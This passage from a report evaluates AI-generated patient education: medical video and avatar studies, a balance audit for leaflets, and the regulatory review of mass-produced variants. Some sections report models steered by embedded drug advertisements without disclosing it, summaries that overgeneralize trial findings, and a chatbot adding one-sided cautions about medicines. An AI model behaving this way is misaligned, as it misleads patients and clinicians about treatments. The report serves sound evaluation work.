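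A later test used newer models. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) designed and tested a scoring sheet for AI-generated health content, with ten headings that include accuracy, safety and completeness. On November 21, 2025, the researchers gave ten video prompts to OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1, and ten image prompts to the same companies' image tools. Four clinical pharmacists rated the 40 results without being told which model had made them.

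For both companies, more than 30% of the ratings were unfavourable under every heading except the one on whether the content avoided coercion and manipulation, which was one of ten. In the same pilot, more than 90% of the ratings for Gemini 2.5 Pro's written answers to health questions from Reddit were favourable under nine of the ten headings, although different clinicians rated those answers.

The 30% figure is not an error rate for video. The main results combine images with videos, and only 20 of the 40 items were videos, one for each combination of prompt and model. Some prompts deliberately asked for something unsafe or contrary to medical guidelines, which a hospital would not do. (*Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Safeguards* tested such requests separately in June 2025, and Sora produced potentially harmful videos for 26 of 50.) A short clip also loses marks on the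 sheet for lacking things that only a text would normally include. The pharmacists complained most often about missing references (85 times), followed by factual errors (58) and inaccurate visuals that might confuse or harm someone (43).

In the pilot, health professionals raised many objections to the output of two leading video models, but a hospital can't use the results to estimate what share of ordinary patient videos would be unsafe.

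#### Realistic surgery that makes no medical sense

A stricter test of Google's Veo 3 measured realism and medical sense separately, though it didn't involve patient education. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Are Surgeons from Surgical World Models?*, took 50 moments from recordings of two operations, keyhole removal of the womb and pituitary surgery through the nose. They gave Veo 3 a single frame from each moment and had it generate the next eight seconds. Four surgeons, two for each operation, compared the results with what had really happened.

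The table gives the average scores for the womb operation, out of 5, at three points in the clip.

| What the surgeons scored | After 1 second | After 3 seconds | After 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 3.72 | 3.69 | 3.56 |
| Handling of instruments | 3.36 | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Response of the tissue | 3.06 | 2.06 | 1.64 |
| Surgical purpose | 3.11 | 2.03 | 1.61 |

The clips looked almost as good at the end as at the start, but every other aspect of them got much worse. For pituitary surgery, the score for surgical purpose fell to 1.13 by the eighth second. In one clip, a suction tube dragged away a block of absorbent foam instead of drawing fluid from the surface. Another showed an instrument that does not exist. Problems with image quality made up only 6.2% of the errors the surgeons recorded for the womb operation and 2.8% for the pituitary operation.

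This test was harsh because the surgeons judged each video against the real recording, so a video could lose marks for showing a reasonable next step that the real surgeon had not taken. A hospital making a patient video would describe the action it wanted. But Veo 3's scores did not improve consistently when Chen and colleagues specified which stage the operation had reached.

Because accuracy declines within eight seconds, reviewers who look only at the opening frame or the first second or two of a clip will see its most accurate part.

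#### Models from 2026

In the newest test, the researchers did describe the action. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *REMEDY*, gave five video models the first frame of each of 900 real clips of clinical procedures, with written instructions for what should happen next. For cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the instructions specified hands on the lower half of the breastbone, straight vertical arms and a steady rhythm. Anyone can download all five models, which include MiniMax-H3, released in 2026.

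A generated clip passed only if it showed every essential step on a checklist and contained no critical failure. MiniMax-H3 had the highest pass rate, at only 28.25%. More than half of the 900 cases were operations such as knee replacement, so the results for individual tasks are more useful to someone making videos for patients. MiniMax-H3's pass rate was 74% for physical examinations, 68% for wound care, 16% for injections and 5% (one clip out of 20) for CPR.

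Some models left out the key action or started it without finishing. Others showed deformed bodies, extra limbs, or tools that moved without touching the patient or having any effect. Some clips had double images or a camera that drifted until the procedure was hard to see.

At MiniMax-H3's rate for injections, a hospital would need about six attempts, on average, to get one correct clip. Someone who knows how to inject would have to identify the correct one. Longer videos are more likely to contain an error. If each scene in a wound-care video has a 68% chance of being correct, and the errors are independent, a five-scene video has about a 15% chance of being entirely correct. The hospital can regenerate faulty scenes only if a reviewer notices them.

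Smooth video did not indicate correct technique. LTX-2.5 scored 98.7 on technical continuity, a measure that deducts points for frozen, repeated or black frames, while MiniMax-H3 scored 70.5, the lowest of the five models. A reviewer who rejected clips for glitches alone would have preferred LTX-2.5, although it passed only 6% of the time for injections and never for CPR.

These figures have two main limitations. First, an AI model, GPT-4o, did most of the judging from sampled frames. On 450 clips that people also reviewed, it largely agreed with them about which ones passed, but less so on finer points of technique. Human raters who ranked the clips without knowing which model had made them also put MiniMax-H3 first. Second, Tan and colleagues did not test Sora, Veo or any other closed commercial system, and some of those may do better. The clips were also meant as general teaching demonstrations,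 not specifically for patients.

### Avatars, and what their studies measured

Avatar videos have the best reported results, but the studies mostly measured whether viewers liked and trusted them. *AI-Generated Avatar Videos for Postoperative Patient Education Among Health Care Workers* (Haider, Prabha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine videos of about a minute each, made from ten handouts about recovery from surgery. Making all nine took two to three hours, including a quality review. The study randomly assigned 38 volunteers at the Mayo Clinic, who were staff, researchers and students rather than patients, to watch the videos or read the handouts.

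The video group averaged 8.9 out of 10 on a knowledge quiz and the handout group 8.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Viewers rated the videos as clearer and more engaging. They also rated the videos much higher for helping them remember the information (4.4 out of 5, against 3.4 for the handouts), but the quiz results did not confirm this benefit.

The researchers did not score the accuracy of the videos because the scripts came from the handouts. But they had edited the scripts to sound more conversational. A hospital that does the same should compare the final script with the approved handout before an avatar reads it.

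In *Artificial Intelligence Physician Avatars for Patient Education*, the same team (Haider, Prabha and colleagues, 2025) had already tested an avatar that answered questions, built from photographs and a 15-second voice recording of a Mayo Clinic plastic surgeon. The surgical team approved a fixed set of video answers on ten topics, such as pain and drains. When a patient asked a question aloud, a language model matched it to a topic and the system played the approved answer, so the model could not add anything of its own.

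Thirty of the surgeon's patients asked a total of 300 questions. The system responded properly to 297, missed one and played the wrong answer to two. These counts are the closest the avatar studies come to an error rate. An answer about stitches is wrong for a patient who asked about a drain, even if everything in it is true. At the 95% confidence level, the true rate of such mismatches could be as high as 2.4%, and it might be higher outside the study, where patients would not have a list of the ten topics to look at.

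All 30 patients agreed that the avatar was trustworthy and its information believable, although most could tell it wasn't a real person. The researchers think this was partly because the patients already knew the surgeon and the hospital. This trust is a good reason to use a familiar face for approved advice, but patients would probably have believed a wrong answer too, and sellers who invent doctors for their advertisements rely on the same trust.

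Some avatars do not use pre-approved answers. *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups* (2025) showed people in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States two short videos of an avatar answering questions about hip replacement and delirium. A language model had written the answers with the help of a hospital document. Viewers, who could not have known this from the screen, rated statements about the avatar on a seven-point scale. Such an avatar can make any mistake that a chatbot can, so chatbots' error rates are a better guide to its safety than viewers' opinions.

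*Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Strabismus Surgery Video-Based Education* (Chen, Stinnett and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-minute video, made using all three methods, about surgery for misaligned eyes. Claude Sonnet wrote the script, and three ophthalmologists checked its facts. Avatars of two of those doctors read the script, intercut with clips that Sora and a video editing tool generated.

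Thirty patients watched the video before their operations. They rated it 4.3 out of 5 for improving their understanding of the condition and 4.5 for easing their fears, and most did not realise that AI had made it. The researchers reported no accuracy score for the generated clips, which earlier tests found to be the least reliable part, and patients are not qualified to judge the clips' accuracy themselves.

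The video didn't say when patients could drive again, how long their eyes would stay red or when the pain would ease, and some patients asked about these things in their comments. A hospital could collect such questions after each operation and add the answers to the next version of the script.

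## Whether AI-generated materials present benefits and risks evenly

A leaflet can pass every fact check and still mislead patients about a treatment. It might leave out a serious risk, apply a finding to people the researchers never studied, or describe one treatment favorably and barely mention a competing one. Accuracy scores can miss all of these faults. The cancer-drug chatbots scored well on accuracy partly because they left out precautions.

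Balance therefore needs a separate check. Researchers have measured omissions directly in patient leaflets written by models, but the main evidence on exaggerated findings, commercial influence and excessive warnings comes from other kinds of AI output, so applying it to leaflets is an inference.

### An audit for one leaflet

Suppose a hospital wants a leaflet for men who have a small groin hernia that causes little trouble and are deciding whether to have it repaired. A model writes:

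"Hernia repair is a routine operation that removes the bulge and usually stops the ache. In 95 of every 100 men, the hernia has not come back five years later. Most men go home the same day. As with any operation, there is a small risk of infection. Some men notice discomfort afterwards. Your surgeon can talk to you about dates."

Suppose the evidence (invented for this example) supports every sentence. It also shows that 1 in 100 men gets an infection and that 10 in 100 still have pain a year after the operation. Surgeons can't reliably predict who those 10 will be. Men with few symptoms can reasonably wait and have check-ups instead.

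Before reading an AI-generated leaflet, the reviewer auditing it uses the evidence to list the material benefits, harms, alternatives and uncertainties. An item is material if it could change what a reasonable patient decides or does next.

The auditor then gives each item 0 to 2 points on each of three measures: presence, prominence and wording. For presence, an item gets 2 for a full account and 1 for a partial one. For prominence, it gets 2 if it is as easy to notice as the main benefit and 1 if it is harder to notice. For wording, it gets 2 if it is clear and specific, 1 if it is vague and 0 if it is likely to mislead. A missing item gets 0 on all three.

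| Item | Presence | Prominence | Wording | Total (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit: removes the bulge and usually the ache | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Benefit: no return within five years in 95 of 100 men | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Harm: infection in 1 of 100 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Harm: pain after a year in 10 of 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Alternative: waiting, with check-ups | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertainty: who will have lasting pain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

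The benefits average 6 and the harms 3. "Some men notice discomfort afterwards" is true, but most readers will imagine a sore groin for a week. The leaflet's worst fault is that it never mentions waiting as an option, so a man who reads it may not realise he has a choice.

A balanced version needs only nine more words:

"If your hernia causes little trouble, it is reasonable either to have it repaired or to wait and have check-ups. An operation removes the bulge and usually stops the ache. Of every 100 men who have the operation, 95 have no return of the hernia within five years, 10 still have pain a year later and 1 gets an infection. Surgeons cannot reliably predict who will have lasting pain."

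The items follow the international standards for patient decision aids, materials that help people choose between treatments. According to *Deciding on the location for receiving parenteral antimicrobial therapy*, an aid must describe each available option and its positive and negative features. *Decision aids for thrombolytic therapy in acute ischemic stroke* explains that the full checklist has 44 criteria, ten of which are meant to protect patients from harmful bias.

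The point scores are a rough addition that nobody has validated. A hospital should use them to find weak rows, not to rank its leaflets, and should have two people score each leaflet separately. The list can also be one-sided. A surgeon working alone might not think to include waiting as an option, so a nurse and a former patient should help write the list. A leaflet for men who have already had the operation doesn't need the row on alternatives.

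Decision aids written by people usually present both positive and negative features. *Appraising the Quality of Patient Decision Aids for Brain and Heart Health* found that 96% of 51 aids presented them in a balanced way. In the stroke review, eight of nine aids described the negative features, and the exception was a manual designed to put positive information first. But people who write decision aids often follow a checklist, so ordinary hospital leaflets may be less balanced. A hospital could put the same checklist in its prompt, but it would still have to check the output, because Zhang and colleagues found that detailed checklists made models more likely to add unsupported claims.

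### What generated leaflets leave out

The most direct evidence on omissions comes from Cohen and colleagues' leaflets on uncommon eye conditions. Surgeons scored all three models lower for completeness than for accuracy, with average completeness scores of 4.15 out of 5 for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 3.95 for Copilot.

Completeness scores fell to 4.10, 4.00 and 3.80 in the seventh-grade versions. Chance could explain drops of that size, but the surgeons' main complaint was that these versions left out long-term surveillance, which could be a serious omission. For example, parents of a child with retinoblastoma, an eye cancer of young children, might stop going to check-ups if the child seems well and they don't know the check-ups are needed.

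The prompt probably caused some of these omissions. The researchers asked for the cause, symptoms, treatments and prognosis in two paragraphs, but not for follow-up. A hospital could add follow-up to its own prompt, but that might not be enough. The surgeons found that the ordinary leaflets omitted the prognosis for several conditions, although the prompt had asked for it.

The study shows that AI-generated leaflets omit information, but it does not show that they favour benefits over harms. Gene therapy, a possible treatment, was among the most common omissions, so some of the missing information concerned a potential benefit. An audit of balance would need to score how fully the leaflets covered the risks of treatment compared with its advantages, and nobody did this.

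Chatbot answers have more obvious safety gaps. About a fifth of the answers in Draelos and colleagues' study lacked an important fact or piece of advice. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in eClinicalMedicine, points to a miscarriage answer that left out emergency precautions. It also criticises chatbots for suggesting that heartburn was probably harmless without considering the patient's history. Heartburn is usually harmless, but a heart attack can feel similar. On the audit's scales, the miscarriage answer would lose points for presence and the heartburn answer for wording.

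*A cross-sectional evaluation of large language model chatbot interfaces*, which tested chatbots' information on shingles, similarly advises clinicians to check the material for missing safeguards before patients see it, and warns that improving its factual accuracy alone may not make it safe.

### How summaries broaden a finding

Leaflet writers often ask a model to summarise a trial, and the summary may apply the result too widely. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether the summaries turned results about the people in a study into statements about a whole group, changed past-tense results to the present tense, or turned descriptions into recommendations.

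In one example, researchers reported that two weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but did not affect body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood sugar in young people with the disease. The summary omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body mass index. Dulaglutide belongs to the same family as the best-known obesity injections, so a parent who read only the summary might expect a child to lose weight.

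The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained at least one broad conclusion. Of the original abstracts, 20 did.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also demanded accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies therefore worsened the results for three of these four. Across the models that received both requests, it roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between the Claude models and the original abstracts, though 31 is more than 20 and the study may have been too small to show whether they differ.

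They also compared three models' summaries of full articles with expert summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the models. The difference in frequency was smaller, because odds ratios exceed ratios of frequencies when the outcome is common. In the table, for example, ChatGPT-4o's 65 is just over three times the original 20, but the odds are more than seven times as high.

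These rates don't apply directly to leaflets. Peters and Chin-Yee counted forms of wording and did not check whether the evidence justified each broad conclusion. A leaflet almost has to use the present tense, and "this drug lowers blood pressure" is a fair sentence if many trials support it. Experts wrote the human summaries for other experts, and a marketing department might exaggerate more. Companies have since replaced the models, which date from March 2025 or earlier, but the problem has not disappeared. In the 2026 check of AI-written claims about cardiology guidelines, one of the five errors overstated the strength of a recommendation.

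Some remedies are simple. A model's temperature controls how random its output is, and setting it to zero instead of 0.7 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. Peters and Chin-Yee also recommend that developers make models report study results in the past tense. When asking a model to write a leaflet, listing the details it must keep is probably safer than asking for accuracy in general.

### When an advertisement reaches the model

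A model may also favour a treatment because of other material included with the request. Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested this in a study published in The Lancet Digital Health on November 11, 2026. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that they gave 33 physician-written cases to 12 models from companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each case appeared either alone or straight after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement.

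The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and in 47.6% with it. In four instances, the share rose from 0% to 100%. The advertisements mostly moved the choice from one suitable drug to another, so a doctor who checked only whether the answer was medically sound would not have noticed the change. They did not clearly increase recommendations for unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs.

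The effect of an advertisement on chatbots' drug recommendations depended heavily on the model, according to Jeannot's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments* (2026), a Swiss doctor's account of a study. The effect exceeded 20 percentage points for all three Gemini models and ranged from 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's models. The three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect. These were the versions available in February 2026.

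The study tested which drug a model recommended, not how it would write a leaflet. The closest evidence comes from responses in which models explained their choice in their own words. Responses that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's arguments, compared with 19.4% for the others. Some of that gap is natural, since any defence of a drug mentions its advantages. But only 29.9% of the written responses mentioned the advertisement, so readers usually could not tell where the arguments came from.

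A hospital's leaflet tool could similarly be exposed to promotional material, for example if a nurse attaches a company brochure as a source or the tool finds the company's website in a search. Omar and colleagues suggest testing AI systems with and without promotional content. A hospital could generate the same leaflet both ways and compare the audit scores for each treatment. If a rival drug drops from a full paragraph to a passing mention, the brochure has probably influenced the text, even if every sentence is correct.

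Removing advertisements would not make models neutral. *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026), a summary from the Japan Science and Technology Agency, describes a Nature Health study of about 880,000 drug recommendations from five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Several products were available for each combination of disease and active ingredient, but the first choice was the same product in 97.5% of cases on average. The models tended to recommend brand-name drugs over generics, which could raise costs considerably. This study did not test leaflets either, but if a leaflet names only the brand, a patient may pay more for a drug with the same active ingredient.

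### Too many warnings

Including every possible warning avoids omissions but can make a leaflet less safe. Suppose the hernia leaflet for men who choose to wait lists 25 possible problems, and the 17th is that a hard, painful bulge needs emergency treatment. A man with a trapped bowel may stop reading before he reaches that warning.

Long lists of warnings can also frighten people away from treatment they need. Doctors have raised this concern about advertisements in which law firms recruit people for lawsuits over drug injuries. *Bad-Drug Ads or Killer Ads* examines this concern for anticoagulants, which many older people take to prevent strokes.

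The best evidence that AI warnings can change treatment comes from a randomised trial at a large public hospital in China, reported in *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). The trial covered more than 10,000 visits and gave some patients access to a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot attached cautions to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine. But when it discussed diagnostic tests, it recommended them without any caution 94.5% of the time.

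Among patients offered the chatbot, the share who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from a baseline of 87%, and the share who had a test rose by 2.7 points from 23%. Only 17% of these patients used the chatbot. If the whole effect came from those users, the chatbot reduced their chance of a prescription by about 27 points.

Chen and colleagues found no sign of worse health in the short term, and prescriptions fell most among doctors who had prescribed most. Some of the prescriptions that were no longer written were therefore probably unnecessary. But the researchers can't rule out that some patients lost appropriate treatment, or that some of the extra tests were useless. Patients with access also reported less satisfaction and less intention to follow their doctor's advice.

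Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to developers' fear of legal liability. That is plausible, but the trial does not establish the cause, because they randomised only access to the chatbot and did not vary how cautious it was. Caution about antibiotics can be good medicine. The one-sided advice on tests is harder to defend, since tests can produce false alarms and lead to needless procedures. A leaflet about a scan should go through the same audit as one about a drug.

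It is uncertain how far the trial applies to leaflets, because its chatbot talked to people before they had seen a doctor. Caution about medicines makes more sense at that stage than in a leaflet for someone with a prescription. Models may also hedge more when they write for the public. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of 41 models on 19 mental health cases, found that many answered clinicians much as a colleague would, but hedged and simplified their recommendations for patients and caregivers. The audit could not determine whether these changes were appropriate. A hospital could also request a version of each leaflet written for clinicians, then check whether the patient version omits a treatment or adds a warning.

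The shingles study suggests putting a short explanation and the key safety actions first, then the details and sources. In the hernia leaflet, the instruction about a hard, painful bulge would go at the top and the rarer problems on the back. The fair-balance rules give a drug company less freedom to arrange information this way.

### Equal space for unequal evidence

Suppose the hospital now gives the hernia leaflet three paragraphs of equal length, one on the operation, one on waiting and one on a herbal cream that supposedly strengthens the muscle wall. Patients may conclude from the equal space that the cream has about as much evidence behind it as the operation. This is false balance, and it should count as a fault even if each paragraph is accurate.

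The space given to each point should depend on the strength of the evidence and what is at stake for the patient. A 1-in-10,000 risk of death may deserve more attention than a 1-in-5 chance of a dry mouth. Leaving out the cream isn't always best, since some patients will have seen it advertised. One sentence is enough for them, such as "No good study has shown that creams help."

The wording of a request can lead a model to include weak options in a leaflet. *Curbside Chatbots* found that when models were asked for a particular type of treatment, such as a procedure, they more often named options whose suitability as a first choice they had rated below zero. A nurse who asks only for "a leaflet on procedures for depression" may therefore get a respectful account of a treatment that the same model would advise against trying first. This is an inference from the models' recommendations, since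 the audit did not test leaflets.

AI systems can also obscure disputes and gaps in the evidence when they combine many sources into one answer, as DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*. The paper does not measure how often this happens. If surgeons were truly divided over whether men with small hernias should wait, the leaflet should give both views similar space rather than confidently recommend one.

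An auditor can't tell real disagreement from false balance from the layout alone, so the list of material items should record how strong the evidence is for each one. A leaflet could then get full marks for presence and wording by covering the herbal cream in one plain sentence, and would lose points for wording if it gave the cream a paragraph as hopeful as the one on surgery.

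## What happens when content is produced faster than it can be reviewed

Suppose the maker of the weekly obesity injection uses a model to turn one approved leaflet into 10,000 variants for different ages, languages, clinics and channels. At one minute per variant, the model finishes in a week. If a medical, a legal and a regulatory reviewer each spend 30 minutes on every variant, the review takes 15,000 hours (10,000 × 3 × 0.5), or roughly eight person-years at about 1,850 working hours a year.

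Three reviewers who did nothing else would take about 2.7 years, and the drug's label could well change before they finished. To finish in a month, the company would need nearly 100 reviewers. If it gave the three reviewers three months instead, each would have less than three minutes per variant. These figures cover only one round of review.

### Where the volume figures come from

The main figures on growth come from Veeva, a review software vendor, which reports that drug companies produced 29% more material in the United States in 2023 than in 2022, and 7% more worldwide. The 2026 pharmaphorum article *Is AI the missing link in fixing MLR* presents the 29% as a 2025 benchmark, but the data are from 2023.

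Veeva also found that field teams, mainly sales representatives, rarely or never use 77% of approved content. That figure dates from late 2022 and appears in Veeva's *Digital Content More Than Doubles Promotional Response*. Veeva (2025) updated the share to nearly 80%.

Veeva has unusually broad data because its software records the activity of most of the industry's sales representatives, but it also profits when companies worry about volume and waste. Both figures concern material for health professionals, so they may not hold for patient leaflets. If 77% of the 10,000 variants went almost unused, reviewers would spend about 11,550 of their 15,000 hours on those variants.

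Output that grows 29% a year doubles in under three years, which is slow compared with going from one leaflet to 10,000 in a week. Veeva reports that approval times held steady as volume rose, even though the number of reviewers stayed flat or fell. Companies may have reused more approved material, or reviewers may have given each piece less attention, but Veeva's averages don't show which happened.

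### Small changes across many variants

The approved leaflet states that adults in a year-long trial "lost 14% of their body weight on average". One variant might say that adults "typically lost 14%", which is arguable, and another that they "lost 14% or more", which is false.

Abhi Basu argues in the pharmaphorum article that human copywriters change approved wording in predictable ways that experienced reviewers recognise, whereas models produce whatever reads fluently. Basu gives no data for this comparison and runs a business that helps companies control approved wording. But models do broaden claims when they summarise research, so the concern is reasonable.

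If only 0.5% of 10,000 variants change the meaning, 50 are wrong. A reviewer who has seen the phrase "on average" in 200 variants may not notice when the next one omits it.

Varied wording also makes faults harder to find later. If the FDA demanded a list of all materials with similar claims, as it did over the Ubrelvy advertisement, a search for "lost 14%" would miss a variant in which people "shed about a seventh of their weight".

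### Text that nobody can approve in advance

Suppose the company's website asks each visitor a few questions and has a model write a page on the spot. One visitor reads: "You told us your father had a heart attack. Losing weight can be good for your heart. In our trial, adults lost 14% of their body weight on average."

Each sentence may be true, but together they suggest that the injection prevents heart attacks. If the FDA approved it only for weight loss, the page promotes an unapproved use. Reviewers can approve the model's instructions and sources and read test pages, but they would find this fault only if someone thought to test a page for a visitor with that family history.

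The British code allows for websites with changing parts, and PMCPA's *Guidance about certification* (2016) let companies certify an interactive system by saving a write-protected copy on a CD-ROM. However, a saved copy can't include text that a model generates later.

The company could generate and review every page in advance. Five questions with four possible answers each give 1,024 combinations, which would take three reviewers about 1,540 hours in total. If visitors can type their own answers, the company can't list every combination.

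### Translations

A company that issues versions in 20 languages needs reviewers who together can read all 20. It may be tempted to test the model only in Spanish and assume that its output in the other languages is about as good.

*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) shows that that assumption is unsafe. The study compared AI and professional translations of 148 sections from 34 sets of instructions that a hospital had given to patients. On some measures, the Spanish AI translations were no worse than the professional ones by the study's standard, but the Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali AI translations were consistently worse.

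Other studies suggest that translation quality also depends on the tool. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026), which covers Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese, medical translators found five potentially harmful errors in translations by Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate, and none in those by ChatGPT-4. In research reviewed in *Beyond translation*, more than 90% of sentences were accurate in Spanish and Chinese. In Russian, about 89% were accurate for GPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate, and up to 6% of the instruction sets contained a potentially harmful error.

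Newer models probably translate better, but a company still has the fewest reviewers for the languages in which models have been tested least. If it produced 500 Russian variants and 6% contained an error dangerous to patients, reviewers who read only English would miss all 30.

### Old versions and outside sellers

Suppose the FDA adds a gallbladder warning to the injection's label. All 10,000 variants would then be out of date. For biological products, federal regulation (eCFR) requires a company to "promptly revise all promotional labeling and advertising" after such a change. One reviewer spending ten minutes on each revised variant would need almost 1,700 hours.

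Outdated material is already a problem at ordinary volumes. Reuters Events reported that William McCully, a co-founder of the AI review company AITHENA, said at a 2026 industry conference that companies still release material with out-of-date prescribing information. Basu describes a shared folder that contains the approved wording for a drug and two earlier drafts that nobody has retired. A model with access to the folder may draw on all three, whereas a new employee might ask a colleague which one is current.

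Some versions of a leaflet never enter the manufacturer's system. Medvi blamed an affiliate for the website that the FDA objected to. Any affiliate with a leaflet and an AI tool can now make its own versions, which have no identification codes, so the manufacturer can't find them by searching its records.

A manufacturer may still be responsible for approved material after affiliates alter it. In its guidance on interactive media, the FDA holds a company responsible for promotion on another party's site if the company has even limited control or influence over it. The law firm Mills & Reeve similarly advises that, under the British code, companies remain accountable for posts by third parties they engage. A manufacturer could forbid affiliates to alter approved material, but it would have to check their sites to know whether they complied.

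### Filing rules written for fixed pieces

A company that produced 10,000 variants of a leaflet would have to list all of them on Form 2253 at first use. Even if software fills in the form, OPDP's staff can read only a small share of what arrives, and thousands of near-identical leaflets could make a faulty one harder to find.

The FDA's filing guidance assumes that a company can show the agency everything a user might see. If the company can't submit a working version of an interactive piece, the FDA requires still images of every option, including what appears after right and wrong answers in a quiz. This is possible for a quiz because it has a limited number of answers, but a company can't capture everything a chatbot might write.

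FDA has one document on material that changes constantly, *Fulfilling Regulatory Requirements for Postmarketing Submissions of Interactive Promotional Media* (2014), which covers blogs, social networks, live podcasts and similar media. A company submits the whole site when it first appears, noting which parts are interactive. After that, it sends a monthly list of its active public sites, with each site's name, address and dates, but no screenshots. If access to a site is restricted, the company must send screenshots of the discussion every month.

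The FDA presents this as enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to object if companies follow the procedure. Nearly 13 years later, the FDA still lists the document as a draft that is "not for implementation", but companies use it. In 2019, FDA staff referred companies to it when explaining how to file the monthly list.

The draft predates generative chatbots, so applying it to them takes some guesswork.

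| Material | Closest procedure in the 2014 draft | What the FDA might not see |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot on a drug's website | Whole site at launch, then a monthly list | The answers that individual patients received |
| Chatbot behind a patient login | Monthly screenshots of the content | Little, but staff might have thousands of private conversations to read |
| Email with fixed text | Ordinary filing at first use | Nothing |
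| Email that a model writes for each patient | Unclear, since the text is neither fixed in advance nor part of a live exchange | Most of the versions sent |

A monthly list works for a public blog because FDA staff can open the page and read what everyone else read. If they open a chatbot, they see answers to their own questions, not the answers patients received. The agency could learn more from random samples of real conversations, with patients' identities removed, but the draft includes no request for them.

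### Building from approved parts

The first group of remedies limits what a model can write. A company might divide its leaflet into four slots (a heading, a benefit, a risk and a next step) and approve ten modules for each. Those 40 modules make 10,000 possible leaflets (10 × 10 × 10 × 10). If three reviewers each spent 30 minutes on every module, they would need 60 hours in total, compared with 15,000 hours if they spent the same time on every leaflet.

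Modules prevent most of the small wording changes, because the software copies approved text without rewriting it. They also make updates easier, since the company can replace one risk module and rebuild every leaflet that contains it. The rebuilt leaflets still need a layout check.

Modules that are each accurate can still mislead when combined. For example, reviewers might approve the heading "Obesity raises your risk of a heart attack" for a page about the disease, and "Adults lost 14% of their body weight on average" for a page about the drug. If the software puts the two together, readers may conclude that the drug prevents heart attacks, just as the personalised page suggested. OPDP objects to such combinations. The lawyers' article in Life Science Leader lists juxtaposition and selective omission among the reasons for OPDP's recent letters.

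Balance can fail in the same way. A benefit module and a risk module of equal length balance each other, but a page with three benefit modules and one risk module may be unbalanced.

Reviewers could check the modules in pairs. Four slots of ten modules give 600 pairs from different slots, which would take 900 hours to review at the same rate, or 6% of the time needed for the full review. Reviewers would catch the heart attack problem but could miss a false impression that takes three modules to create. The company can also write rules, such as never putting a statement about heart disease beside a weight-loss result, but a rule only stops combinations that somebody foresaw.

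A claims library gives the model more freedom. The model may write its own headings and linking sentences but must take every statement about the drug from the library. This should prevent invented trial results and unsupported comparisons, as long as software confirms that the approved wording is unchanged. Basu would store each claim with its evidence, its permitted audiences and the misstatements writers are most likely to make.

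The linking words can still change the message. Suppose the library contains "Some people get inflammation of the pancreas, which can be severe" and "Most side effects are mild". A model could join these claims with "but", which would play down the warning even though the company had approved every other word. The model could also leave out the warning.

In *From automation to oversight*, Holah (2026) warns that companies' reference libraries often contain duplicates and outdated documents, and that their claims do not always link clearly to evidence. Holah runs a review business at IQVIA, which would gain if companies cleaned up these libraries, but Holah is also admitting an obstacle to the AI tools IQVIA promotes.

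The reported savings are hard to judge. Basu cites an unnamed software vendor whose clients saw up to 50% fewer reviews and 86% fewer submission errors when they managed claims this way. "Up to" describes only the best client's result, and a drop in submission errors doesn't show that fewer errors reached patients.

### Reviewing by risk

Companies can also review some variants more closely than others. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 variants change only a clinic's name and telephone number, 900 simplify the wording, and 100 are for a new audience or make a new claim. Software checks the first group, one reviewer reads each variant in the second group for 30 minutes, and all three reviewers do the same for each variant in the third. The review takes 600 hours in total, or 4% of the original figure.

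Risk tiers keep routine changes from delaying the pieces that need expert attention, but a variant can be assigned to the wrong tier. If 1% of the 9,000 variants classed as routine contain a change that matters, 90 reach patients without human review.

A similarity score is a poor way to choose the tier because it misses small but dangerous cuts and can't detect a change of context. If the company approved the leaflet for adults and then sent it to a clinic for teenagers, the score would be 100%, but the leaflet might now promote an unapproved use. Assigning tiers by the kind of change would be safer. Any change to a number, a risk, an instruction, a picture or the intended reader could require a full review, however small it looked.

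### What a sample can prove

A company might instead review a random sample and release the rest if the sample is clean. If reviewers read 300 of the 10,000 variants, each faulty variant has a 97% chance of being left out of the sample. If 100 variants were faulty, the chance that the sample included none of them would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. After a clean sample of 300, the company can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 100 variants, or 1%, are faulty, but it could still release that many wrong leaflets.

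Larger samples narrow the limit, but the hours rise quickly.

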